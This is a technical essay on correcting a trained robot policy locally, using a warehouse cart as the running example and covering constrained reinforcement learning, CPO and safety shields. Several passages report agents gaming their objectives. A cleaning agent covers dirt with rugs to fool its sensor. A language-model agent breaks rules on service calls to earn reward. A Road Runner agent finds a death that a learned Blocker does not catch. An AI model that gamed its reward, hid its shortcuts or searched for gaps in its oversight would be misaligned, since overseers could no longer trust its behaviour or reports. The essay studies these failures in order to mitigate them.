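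Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, tracked which action an Atari-playing agent rated best in each state. A typical update changed that choice in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates this would take, the median guess was 1,000. Even late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update changed about 5% of choices. The changes were far smaller when the researchers trained only a linear function instead of a deep network.

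Including examples of the old behavior reduces the damage but may leave a lot of it. Kresse and colleagues fine-tuned their car controllers on the failures together with safe examples from the original controller. All the resulting controllers passed verification, but the output had changed in 97% of states for one type of controller and 48% for another. Their own local repair, applied to the first type, changed the output in 8% of states. These percentages count any change above one millionth, even harmless ones. The average change in the 48% controller was no larger than in the locally repaired one, although the two started from different networks.

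### What "change nothing else" can mean

Whether 48% counts as a lot depends on what the supervisor wanted to preserve. She could mean at least three things:

- **Same actions:** in every state outside the scope, the corrected policy chooses what the base policy chose.
- **Same trajectories:** from the same starting conditions, the agent passes through the same states in the same order.
- **Same task success:** every delivery that used to succeed still does.

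Three versions of the cart show how these differ. Assume a dock door closes at a fixed time and the engineers compare runs on a set of recorded deliveries.

| What happens after the fix | Same actions outside the scope | Same trajectories | Same task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cart slows only in the bay and the braking strip, and reaches the dock after the door has closed | Yes | No | No |
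| The cart does 2.9 m/s in the corridors and still delivers on time | No | No | Yes |
| The cart turns the wrong way in an aisle that no recorded delivery uses | No | Yes | Yes |

If the cart's actions outside the correction's scope stay the same, its trajectory is guaranteed to stay the same only on deliveries that never enter that scope, and only if the surroundings behave as before. A delivery that passes through the bay can still arrive too late, even if the cart does exactly the right thing in every corridor. Identical trajectories on the recorded deliveries are no evidence about states those deliveries never visited.

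Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, measured how much the definitions differ in practice, using simulated humanoids that sometimes fell behind or fell over after a push. They froze all the old parameters and added recovery skills, each with an entry rule that determines when it takes over. Freezing the parameters doesn't by itself preserve behavior, because a new skill can take over in a state the old controller handled well. So they required each entry rule to stay off in every state of the recorded successful runs. If the simulator is deterministic and the skill has no effect before it takes over, each of those runs must then repeat exactly, because it starts in the same state and, at every step, the same controller picks the same action, which leads to the same next state.

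With this requirement, all 83 protected runs stayed identical. When Li and colleagues dropped it, 46 of them changed, but only 8 of those failed. The other 38 took a different course and still succeeded, so a test of task success would not have detected the change. However, the controllers recovered from fewer new pushes with the requirement (122 of 192) than without it (144 of 192).

Conditions in a warehouse never repeat exactly, so the engineers could check for identical trajectories only in a simulator. They also can't require identical trajectories for deliveries through the bay, because the supervisor has asked for those deliveries to change. A workable specification might require identical trajectories in simulation for deliveries that stay out of the bay and its braking strip. For deliveries through the bay, it might require the cart to keep its old actions outside those areas and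 to arrive before the dock door closes. If the door closes less than 8 seconds after the base cart used to arrive, the cart can't arrive in time without driving faster somewhere else, and the supervisor will have to decide whether she cares more about arriving on time or keeping the old actions.

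## Can training make the agent obey the correction?

The cart learned to drive by reinforcement learning, so an obvious way to correct it is to train it further to avoid speeding in the bay. Engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward for every second of speeding, or leave the reward unchanged and set a limit on how much speeding they will accept. Both methods often reduce violations a lot, but they don't make violations impossible, and they can change how the cart drives anywhere in the warehouse.

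### Choosing a penalty by hand

Suppose the cart loses 1 point for every second a delivery takes, and the engineers deduct another w points for every second of speeding in the bay. If the cart obeys the limit, the delivery takes 8 seconds longer and it loses 8 points. If it ignores the limit, it speeds for 3.3 seconds and loses 3.3w points. The cart does better by obeying only if w is above 2.4. With w = 2, even perfect training produces a cart that speeds through the bay on every trip. If the warehouse later triples the deduction for delivery time, the threshold rises to 7.2, and a speeding penalty of w = 5 is no longer enough.

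Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, gives the general condition for a single penalty λ on any run that contains a violation. Let V_s\* be the highest reward the agent can get by breaking the rule and V_c\* the highest it can get while keeping it. The best policy keeps the rule exactly when

λ > V_s\* − V_c\*

Engineers rarely know either number. If they choose an enormous penalty to be safe, an agent that learns by trial and error may never learn to do its job. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned its reward but left the safe area far too often. With a penalty of 5, it rarely left the safe area but never learned to earn any reward.

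Finding penalty sizes that work gets harder with each added correction. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained a game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and almost never running out of energy. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement, in every combination. With only the first requirement, several of the 7 runs produced a good policy. With two requirements, 2 of 49 runs did, and with all three, none of the 343 runs did.

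### Setting a limit instead of a price

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the cost separate from the reward. It adds to the usual states, actions and rewards a cost function C and a limit d. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Each further correction gets its own cost and limit. The engineers now need to know only how much speeding the supervisor will tolerate, not what a second of speeding is worth in points.

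Because the limit applies to an average, training can concentrate the violations in a few trips. If the engineers set d to 0.33 seconds of speeding per trip, the best policy crosses the bay at 3 m/s on one trip in ten, chosen at random, because every fast crossing saves 8 seconds. A limit of zero would rule this out in theory, but the engineers can only estimate the average from a finite number of trips.

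### How the Lagrangian method finds the penalty

The most common way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty and let training adjust its size. The method combines reward and cost into one function, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, called the *multiplier*, is never negative and acts as the penalty. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost, J_C.
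2. Improve the policy with any ordinary reinforcement-learning method, using reward minus λ times cost as the reward.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(J_C − d), or with 0 if that is negative. The step size η sets how fast the penalty changes.

If the agent exceeds the limit, the penalty goes up. If it stays below the limit, the penalty goes down and the reward counts for more again.

Suppose the limit is 0.1 seconds of speeding per trip, η = 0.3, and, for simplicity, every round finds the best policy for the current λ.

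| Round | λ | Speed in the bay | Speeding per trip | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 m/s | 3.33 s | +0.97 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 3 m/s | 3.33 s | +0.97 |
| 3 | 1.94 | 3 m/s | 3.33 s | +0.97 |
| 4 | 2.91 | 1 m/s | 0 s | −0.03 |
| 22 | 2.37 | 3 m/s | 3.33 s | +0.97 |

The method finds the threshold of 2.4 without anyone calculating it, but λ doesn't settle there. While the cart obeys, λ falls by 0.03 per round until the penalty is again too small to deter speeding. Over many rounds the cost averages 0.1 seconds, as required, but no single round produces a cart with that cost. The engineers will ship the policy from one particular round, so they have to check whether that policy obeys or speeds.

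Real training changes a policy gradually, which reduces these swings but doesn't eliminate them. In tests by Achiam and colleagues, a method of this type usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. Their four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

A constraint's multiplier can grow too large if the agent can't meet the constraint or takes a long time to learn to meet it. For the first 7.5 million training steps, Roy and colleagues required their character never to touch the ground. They then replaced this rule with a feasible one, but the multiplier had already grown so large that the policy's performance collapsed and didn't recover. Rescaling the weights on the reward and all constraints so that they add up to 1 prevented this.

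The multiplier also rises only if the cart speeds during training, which is a reason to train in a simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) criticizes constrained methods for this kind of unsafe exploration, and trains robot policies inside a learned video model that predicts the cost of their actions.

### What the cost should count

Choosing the limit d can take as much guesswork as choosing a penalty if the cost is an arbitrary score. Roy and colleagues therefore use *indicator costs*, which are 1 at every step where a given behavior occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is then the share of steps with that behavior, so a designer can state d directly as a percentage.

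They tested this in a small arena with five requirements. The character could spend at most 1% of steps above a speed limit, 1% in lava, 1% with too little energy, 10% without looking at the marker and 40% off the ground. When they imposed one requirement at a time, the character learned to meet it and still reached its goal. With all five imposed together, it settled into a trivial behavior that met the requirements but failed the task entirely.

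They fixed this by adding success as a sixth constraint, requiring the character to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The character then satisfied all the requirements and completed the task. Learning was fastest when the multiplier for success also increased the weight of the ordinary reward, which gives the character credit for getting closer to the goal. A version with four behavioral requirements and a success constraint of 80% also worked in a much larger world with buildings and mountains, after up to 50 million training steps.

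The effect of a percentage limit depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose an obedient cart spends 10 seconds of a 500-second delivery in the bay, or 2% of all steps. If the engineers write the correction as "speeding in the bay on at most 1% of steps", the cart could speed there for about 5 seconds, half the time an obedient cart spends in the bay. At 3 m/s, it would cross about three quarters of the bay's length in that time.

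The base cart does even better under this rule because it crosses the bay in 3.3 seconds of a 492-second delivery, so it speeds on only 0.7% of its steps. It already satisfies the constraint, so the multiplier stays at zero and training changes nothing. The engineers would report a violation rate below the limit even though the cart has never slowed down.

The engineers can fix this by limiting speeding as a share of the steps in the bay. A limit of 1% fits into the same framework if the cost is +0.99 for each speeding step in the bay, −0.01 for each slow step there and 0 everywhere else, with d = 0. The total cost is then at most zero exactly when the cart speeds on no more than 1% of its steps in the bay. For the base cart, every step in the bay adds 0.99, so the multiplier rises immediately. If the supervisor cares about whether a trip contains any speeding, the engineers can instead assign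 a cost of 1 to each trip that does and 0 to the rest. The average cost is then the probability of a violation on a trip.

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) make a similar choice for a robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs that has to stand up. They wanted to constrain its final pose but not how it got there, so they measured the pose only at the last step instead of averaging over the whole episode. They used only constraints and no reward, and the multipliers set the weights between the constraints. The robot stood up in simulation and, without further training, in reality. Policies trained with five hand-designed rewards failed to reach the upright pose in simulation. A cart engineer could similarly measure speed as the cart enters the bay, which would catch late braking but not speeding further in.

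### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method gives no guarantees about the intermediate policies it produces during training. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, to keep every intermediate policy close to satisfying the limit as well. CPO uses *advantages*. The reward advantage A(s, a) of an action is how much more total reward it leads to than the current policy's usual behavior in state s, and the cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the same for cost.

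Starting from the current policy π_k, each update looks for a new policy π that solves

maximize the average of A(s, a)

subject to J_C(π_k) + (average of A_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ

γ is the discount factor. The averages are over the states π_k visits and the actions π would choose there. The second line predicts the new policy's cost from data about the old one. The *KL divergence* measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. The policies within distance δ of π_k form the *trust region*. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, as the corrected cart does, so the prediction is reliable only for small changes to the policy.

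Sometimes no policy in the trust region satisfies the predicted limit, for example right after a bad update. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores the reward and moves in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. In both cases, CPO checks the proposed step against the recorded data and shortens it if necessary. It calculates the penalty afresh at every update, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts the previous one.

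Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one update can overshoot the limit:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the expected future cost would change if the agent followed the new policy for one action and the old one from then on.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.141. Multiplying by 0.99 and dividing by (1 − 0.99)² gives a slack of about 1,400ε. An indicator cost is at most 1 per step, so the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, even if the cart speeds at every step. The bound therefore adds information only if ε is below about 0.07.

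For the cart, ε is likely to be much larger. Suppose the old policy brakes just in time and the new one brakes one decision (0.1 seconds) later. The cart enters the bay at about 1.26 m/s and speeds for two or three steps, so ε is roughly 2 after discounting. The theorem then guarantees only that the cost will be at most about 2,800, which is far above the worst possible cost of 100. Even with ε = 1, reducing the slack to a single step would require a δ of about 0.000000005, two million times smaller than before, which would make training impractically slow.

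The theorem also assumes that each update solves the problem exactly, while the practical algorithm uses approximations and a limited sample of runs. The theorem concerns average cost, so it wouldn't rule out a violation on any particular trip even if the numbers were better. It does explain why small steps are safer than large ones, but anyone who relies on CPO for the cart is relying on test results.

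CPO worked well on the paper's simple tasks, keeping simulated point robots, four-legged robots and a humanoid close to their constraint limits throughout training with small networks. Achiam and colleagues also penalized the agent for the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which almost completely made up for the remaining errors. For the cart, this penalty would begin in the corridor, where the cart has to start braking. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on the same trust-region update.

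### The cart that stops using the bay

Suppose there is a way around the bay that takes 8 seconds. The base cart never uses it, because crossing the bay takes only 3.3 seconds. Crossing at the 1 m/s limit takes 10 seconds, plus the time spent braking beforehand. A cart trained to obey the limit and deliver quickly will therefore take the detour instead.

The cart will probably never settle into crossing the bay slowly. Compared with speeding through the bay, the detour takes 4.7 seconds longer but avoids 3.3 seconds of speeding, so it becomes the better choice once the multiplier reaches 1.4. Slowing down becomes better than speeding only at 2.4. As the multiplier rises from zero, the cart switches to the detour first, its speeding drops to zero, and the multiplier stops rising.

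By taking the detour, the cart never exceeds 1 m/s in the bay and delivers as fast as the rule allows. But the supervisor asked for the cart to slow down in the bay, not to avoid it and add traffic elsewhere. If the detour passes the packing tables, the cart now drives past people there at 3 m/s.

The training worked correctly here. Retraining looks for the best policy under the new conditions instead of adding a rule to the old policy, so the agent's behavior can change wherever a different choice has become worthwhile. The character that Roy and colleagues trained with five constraints is an extreme case, because the easiest solution to find was to obey them by doing nothing useful. The engineers can add constraints, such as a minimum share of deliveries through the bay, but only to prevent the side effects they think of.

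### Staying close to the base policy

A more general remedy is to limit how far the new policy can move from the base policy, usually by penalizing the KL divergence between them. CPO's trust region limits only how far each update moves the policy, so a hundred small updates can still take it far from the base policy. Achiam and colleagues' theorems relate the average divergence between any two policies to the difference in their rewards and costs, which gives this remedy some theoretical support, although the factors are as large as in the bound above.

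However, limiting the average divergence doesn't protect the cart's route. Suppose a delivery consists of 5,000 decisions and the limit is 0.01. At the junction before the bay, the base policy heads for the bay with a probability of 99%, and the new policy takes the detour with a probability of 99%. The KL divergence at that decision is about 4.5, but averaged over the delivery it is only 0.0009. Crossing the bay slowly, as the correction requires, takes about 100 decisions that the base policy would almost never make. If each of them also has a divergence of 4.5, the average is 0.09. The limit, which was meant to preserve the old behavior, would therefore allow the detour and forbid the slow crossing.

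Engineers can improve on this by applying the limit only outside the correction's scope, and to each decision instead of to the average. Training could then change the cart's behavior freely in the bay and the braking strip, but not at the junction. This comes close to what the supervisor wants. However, training only pushes the cart toward meeting the limit, and only in sampled states, so a rarely used aisle may get no protection. The method also works only if the engineers have included the braking strip in the scope.

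### What recent systems achieve

The same methods now train models with billions of parameters. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) adapts the Lagrangian method to GRPO, a popular way of training language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

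Girgis and colleagues found that this rescaling interferes with the multipliers if the training program first combines the reward and costs into one number. Suppose the reward and a cost have equal weights, but the reward varies ten times as much within the group. The cost then has only a tenth of the reward's influence, and this ratio changes from group to group. Rescaling the reward and each cost separately before combining them solves this.

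The method was tested on a driving model with 3 billion parameters. The model was required to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. On real driving scenes, compliance with the drivable-area rule rose from 78.9% to 92.8%. Compliance with the other two changed by about one percentage point or less, to 95.7% and 98.9%, so all three remained below 99%. The model's score for progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796, and its path was about a third further from the human driver's than before. On a harder set of synthetic scenes, it stayed on the drivable area in only 83.0%. Specifying 99% in such a system therefore sets a target, and engineers still have to measure actual compliance.

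Robot policies show a similar pattern. SafeVLA, introduced in 2025, applies Lagrangian training to large models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compared SafeVLA with the same kind of training without constraints, over 200 episodes per task. In a household navigation task, SafeVLA cut the average safety cost per episode from 13.2 to 1.82, and the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a violation rose from 45% to 59%. In a task that also involved fetching an object, the safety cost fell from 14.1 to 8.98 and the share of clean successes rose from 15% to 34%. Despite these large improvements, the robot still failed or broke a rule in 41% of the navigation episodes and 66% of the fetching episodes.

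The gains also depended on familiar surroundings. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colors of the scene, SafeVLA's cost rose to 3.42 in navigation and 15.1 in fetching, higher than the unconstrained robot's cost in the original colors. The multiplier works only during training, so nothing checks the robot's actions once it is running. *VLSA* (2025) also points out this weakness of such training.

Tayal and Nambi's own method trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation. In states where it can, they train the policy only on the reward, and in other states only on getting back to safety. This reduced the cost to 1.44 in navigation and 5.50 in fetching. To test whether the separation itself helped, they compared it with using the same network in an ordinary Lagrangian penalty on a small wheeled robot. The separated version had a clean success rate of 54%,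 compared with 33% for the penalty. Penalizing the policy only where there is danger seems better suited to a local correction, since the policy is less likely to become cautious everywhere. But the boundary between the two kinds of states is a learned estimate, so the method still provides no guarantee.

### Using the reviewer's interventions as the constraint

In all of these studies, someone had written down what counts as a violation. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the constraint from people who take over a robot's controls when it is about to make a mistake. It keeps the base policy frozen and trains a small network to adjust the policy's proposed movements. A second network learns from the takeovers how a person would change a proposed movement, and how consistent people are about each part of it.

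The constraint is tighter where people are more consistent. For example, the cart's operators in the bay might always choose speeds within about 0.1 m/s of each other, while their steering varies by 0.5 units. The method divides each deviation by the typical spread and squares the result, so a deviation of 0.2 counts as 4 for speed and 0.16 for steering. The cart therefore has to match the operators' speed closely but can look for better ways to steer. A separate term keeps every adjusted movement close to the base policy's proposal.

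Zhao and colleagues tested this on three real tasks, such as plugging in a phone charger, and one simulated task. Training on each task started with about 20 episodes of corrections, followed by 70 episodes of practice, or 25 in the simulation. The average success rate was 91.2%, compared with 38.8% for the base policy and 57.5% and 42.1% for two other training methods. Success at hanging up a bag of snacks rose from 0% to 85%. People had to control the robot during 30.5% of training steps, versus 49.0% for the other method that used interventions.

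On the snack task, imitating the corrections directly worked much worse than using the learned constraint, which suggests that corrections are more useful as evidence about acceptable actions than as actions to copy. Zhao and colleagues note that the estimates of consistency are less reliable where people have rarely intervened. They measured success only on the tasks they trained, so the results don't show what happened to the robot's other skills. But for two tasks, they limited training to the phase that needed precision and left the rest to the frozen policy, a simpler form of protection than any distance limit.

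### When breaking the rule pays

The cart speeds because speeding earns reward, and two recent studies examine this conflict. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt, a bin and a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt. An agent rewarded by the sensor covered two patches with rugs and delivered nothing to the bin. Osei then added a fixed penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for still carrying it at the end. The new agent covered nothing, delivered two of the four patches and ended the run holding a third. Its final sensor score was the same as the first agent's.

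In this small world, the sensor's total gain always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalized acts. If a hard rule stopped the agent after K penalized acts, the amount delivered would be at least the sensor's gain minus K on every run. But Osei trained the agent with a fixed penalty, which doesn't cap the number of penalized acts. The study also used a single layout, and the penalized agent had 20 demonstration episodes to learn from, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the result.

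Shen studied a language-model agent with 4 billion parameters that uses tools to complete jobs. In one set of tasks, the rules limited how many times the agent could call an outside service, but exceeding the limit would get more work done and earn more reward. Shen trained one version on the task reward alone and another with a penalty of 1 for any run that broke the rules. Shen gave each version 48 attempts under a tight limit and 48 under a generous one.

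| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation, tight allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Completed without a violation, tight allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of work done, tight allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Share of work done, generous allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The last row is the most encouraging for local corrections because the penalty did not make the agent avoid the service altogether. When Shen raised the allowance, the agent used the extra calls and did almost as much work as the version trained without a penalty. Shen also based the penalty on a record of the agent's actions, not on its own account of them. This matters because a penalty can lead a model to hide its shortcuts instead of giving them up.

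The penalty also helped on tasks that weren't in the training set. On 32 new tasks where the rules for evidence changed partway through, the agent completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation with the penalty and 53.1% without it. On another set, where an approval created new obligations, the penalty raised that share from 27.1% to 62.5%, so more than a third of attempts were still incomplete or contained a violation.

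These results all come from a model trained with the penalty from the start. Shen also took agents that had already learned to break the rules for reward and continued training them with the penalty. They committed fewer profitable violations than agents that continued without it, but they still committed some. A reviewer's correction usually comes at this stage, because the supervisor can object to the cart's speed only after the cart has learned to drive that way.

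## Can a shield enforce the correction at run time?

The engineers can also leave the cart's policy unchanged and put a shield between the policy and the motors. The shield checks the policy's proposed action ten times a second and replaces it if it would lead to speeding. Training makes speeding rare, but a shield can rule it out if its model of the cart is correct.

To enforce the correction, the shield has to keep the cart out of the losing set, the states from which even full braking comes too late. Its designers therefore need a way to compute the safe set.

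### Building a shield on a grid

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the safe set by treating the problem as a game. In a small version of the cart example, the corridor consists of cells 1 meter long, and the cart can drive at 1, 2 or 3 m/s. Once a second it brakes, holds its speed or speeds up, changing its speed by at most 1 m/s.

1. Write the rule as an automaton, a simple machine that reads what happens at each step and moves between a few states. The speed limit needs only two, "fine" and "violated". The automaton moves to "violated" for good if the cart is in the bay at more than 1 m/s.
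2. Build an abstract model of the environment that keeps only what matters for the rule. Here that is the cart's speed and the number of free cells between it and the bay. Changing between 3 and 2 m/s takes 2.5 meters. The model doesn't record where in its cell the cart is, so it allows for either 2 or 3 cells. Changing between 2 and 1 m/s takes 1 or 2 cells.
3. Combine the two into a *safety game*. At each step the cart picks an action, and an imaginary opponent picks any outcome the model allows. The cart loses if the automaton ever reaches "violated".
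4. Find the *winning region*, the states from which the cart can avoid losing forever, however the opponent plays.
5. In each state of the winning region, allow exactly those actions that keep the cart in the region whatever the opponent picks.

The fourth step works by elimination. At 2 m/s with one free cell ahead, even braking can carry the cart two cells forward, into the bay. The first round removes all states like this, in which every action could break the rule immediately: 2 m/s with fewer than two free cells, and 3 m/s with fewer than three. The second round removes states in which every action could lead to a state that is already gone. At 3 m/s with four free cells, for example, braking can leave the cart at 2 m/s with one free cell. The third round finds nothing more to remove, and the remaining states are the winning region. The allowed actions are then:

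| Speed | 0–1 free cells | 2–3 | 4 | 5–7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | hold | hold | hold, speed up | hold, speed up | hold, speed up |
| 2 m/s | lost | brake | brake, hold | brake, hold | brake, hold, speed up |
| 3 m/s | lost | lost | lost | brake | brake, hold |

A cart doing 3 m/s has to brake once it has fewer than eight free cells (8 meters), although 4 meters would be enough. Three of the four extra meters are needed because this cart decides only once a second, and the coarse grid adds the fourth.

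Some rules need a larger automaton. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a 100-liter water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, which the automaton has to count. Water can flow in at 2 liters per second, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. The game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

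### Offering actions or replacing them

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A *preemptive* shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield comes after the agent and replaces any choice that isn't allowed. The cart needs a post-posed shield because its policy is already trained and has no input for such a list.

Both kinds have a property called *minimal interference*. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, the action could lead to a violation that the agent could not reliably prevent later. This is a strong form of preservation, since the cart does exactly what the base policy would have done wherever the shield allows the proposed action.

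Minimal interference limits how often the shield acts, but not how much it changes the agent's action. The designers choose the replacement in advance, and it can be any allowed action. If the grid cart is moving at 2 m/s with five free cells and proposes to speed up, the shield might make it brake when holding its speed would also have been safe. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its actions so that the shield can pick the highest-ranked allowed action.

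The proof covers only environments that behave as the model describes, because the game counts any event the model rules out as a win for the cart. If the floor is more slippery than the model allows, the proof guarantees nothing about the cart's speed in the bay.

### Braking gradually with a barrier function

A real cart has a continuous range of positions and speeds. For such systems, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The braking formula provides one for the cart:

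h = 1 + 2bd − v²

As before, d is the distance to the bay, v is the speed and b is the strongest braking. The filter requires every action to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number the engineers choose. With α = 1 per second, the cart may use up its remaining margin at a rate of at most 100% per second. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. A cart that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

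The distance d shrinks at rate v, and v changes at the acceleration a, so dh/dt = −2v(a + b). Substituting this into the condition gives a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ αh/(2v) − b

The filter then changes the proposed action as little as possible to satisfy the condition, minimizing the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions. For the cart, it uses the proposed acceleration if that is below the limit and the limit otherwise.

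With b = 1 m/s² and α = 1, a cart moving at 3 m/s, 10 meters from the bay, may accelerate at up to 1 m/s², so the filter doesn't affect a cart holding its speed. At 7 meters the limit reaches zero and the cart starts to slow down, gently at first. Because h is never negative, the filter never requires more than 1 m/s² of braking, so the cart can always comply. Inside the bay, h becomes 1 − v², and a cart at exactly 1 m/s may not accelerate.

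α determines how much of the corridor driving changes. With α = 5, the cart keeps its old speed until 4.6 meters from the bay and then brakes hard. With α = 1, the ride is smoother, but the filter starts changing the cart's speed 2.4 meters earlier.

### Computing the safe set without a formula

For most machines, the safe set can't be written as a one-line formula, but *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes it numerically. It starts from a margin g(s) that is negative wherever the rule is broken. For the cart, g could be 1 − v in the bay and 1 everywhere else. The value V(s) is the worst margin the cart will encounter from state s onward if it acts as well as possible. At 3 m/s and 3 meters from the bay, the cart can't enter it slower than 1.7 m/s, so V is −0.7. The losing set is every state where V is negative.

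If f(s, a) is the state that follows when the cart takes action a in state s, then V satisfies

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

A computer can start with V = g and apply this equation to every state until the values stop changing. This is the same elimination as in the grid game, except that each state gets a margin instead of a yes or no. To allow for wind or worn tires, the engineers add an opponent who picks the worst disturbance after each action. The filter lets the policy's proposed action through as long as the cart stays in the safe set, and otherwise applies the action with the highest value.

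The main obstacle is the number of states. With 100 grid points for each quantity in the state, three quantities give a million states and six give a trillion. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at six dimensions. Beyond that, researchers train a neural network to approximate V, usually giving up the proof.

### From a spoken remark to a new safe set

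Designers normally compute the safe set before the robot starts work, but a reviewer's correction may come while the robot is driving. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to update the set during driving. A person says something like "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model, which relates text to images, draws a box around the matching part of the camera image. The robot uses depth measurements to project the box onto the floor and adds that area to its forbidden zones. It then recomputes V, starting from the old values. This is faster than starting from scratch because a new zone changes V mostly in the area around it.

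Santos and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives in two simulated homes, and only theirs avoided both the physical obstacles and the areas the person had named. A real wheeled robot also stayed out of the taped area and reached its goal in 26 seconds. Without the person's remark, it drove through the tape and reached the goal in 18 seconds.

In a test of timing, the recomputation took 3 seconds. When the remark came too late, the robot entered the forbidden area and could only leave as fast as possible. A cart moving at 3 m/s covers 9 meters in 3 seconds and needs another 4 meters to brake, so the supervisor would have to speak when it is at least 13 meters from the bay. The size of the forbidden zone also depended on the person's wording. Calling a workout area "floormat and weights" produced a zone 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one four times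 too large.

This method can only close off areas. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) added speed limits. A language model turns the remark into a form with fields for the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance and a maximum speed. GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other 8. For the cart, the form would contain "loading bay" and 1 m/s. At every control step, the filter simulates possible futures and gives each candidate action a safety score. It then picks the action closest to the proposed one among those that don't reduce the score too quickly, a condition modeled on barrier functions.

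Feng and colleagues tested six speed rules, such as "Move slowly on the carpet", in five simulated runs each. The robot obeyed the speed rule in 93% of runs, and in 90% it also reached its goal without breaking any other constraint. With a filter that accounted only for obstacles, the figures were 17% and 10%. These results are close to what the supervisor wants, but they don't prove that the robot will always obey. The filter samples a limited number of possible futures over a short period, and the robot still broke speed rules in 7% of runs, even though the simulator gave the filter the robot's exact position and noise-free images.

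### Filters learned from people, pictures and words

If nobody can write down the rule or the model, a network can learn what to block. An early example is *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent learn an Atari game and blocked every action that would have caused a "catastrophe", such as moving the *Pong* paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. A network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then took over the blocking.

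In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the agents caused no catastrophes and still played well. The *Pong* Blocker even stopped an agent that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A comparison agent that received large penalties but wasn't blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. The evidence suggests that as this agent continued to learn, it forgot how bad the forbidden actions were and tried them again.

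*Road Runner* was harder because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The Blocker was supposed to prevent these deaths, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it, which the Blocker didn't classify as a catastrophe. An agent that earns more reward by breaking a rule will, in effect, search for gaps in a learned shield. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels and retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but didn't eliminate deaths.

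The human time needed is the time per decision multiplied by the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker and the number of frames per catastrophe. In *Pong* this was 0.8 seconds × 120 × 166, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already been careful, attempting one catastrophe every 100,000 frames, collecting the same training set would have taken 110 days. The researchers also chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. The cart's speeding doesn't qualify, because a person who intervenes at the painted line is 4 meters too late. A follow-up, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), found that a blocker that used a model of the environment was about 20% more accurate on average than one without.

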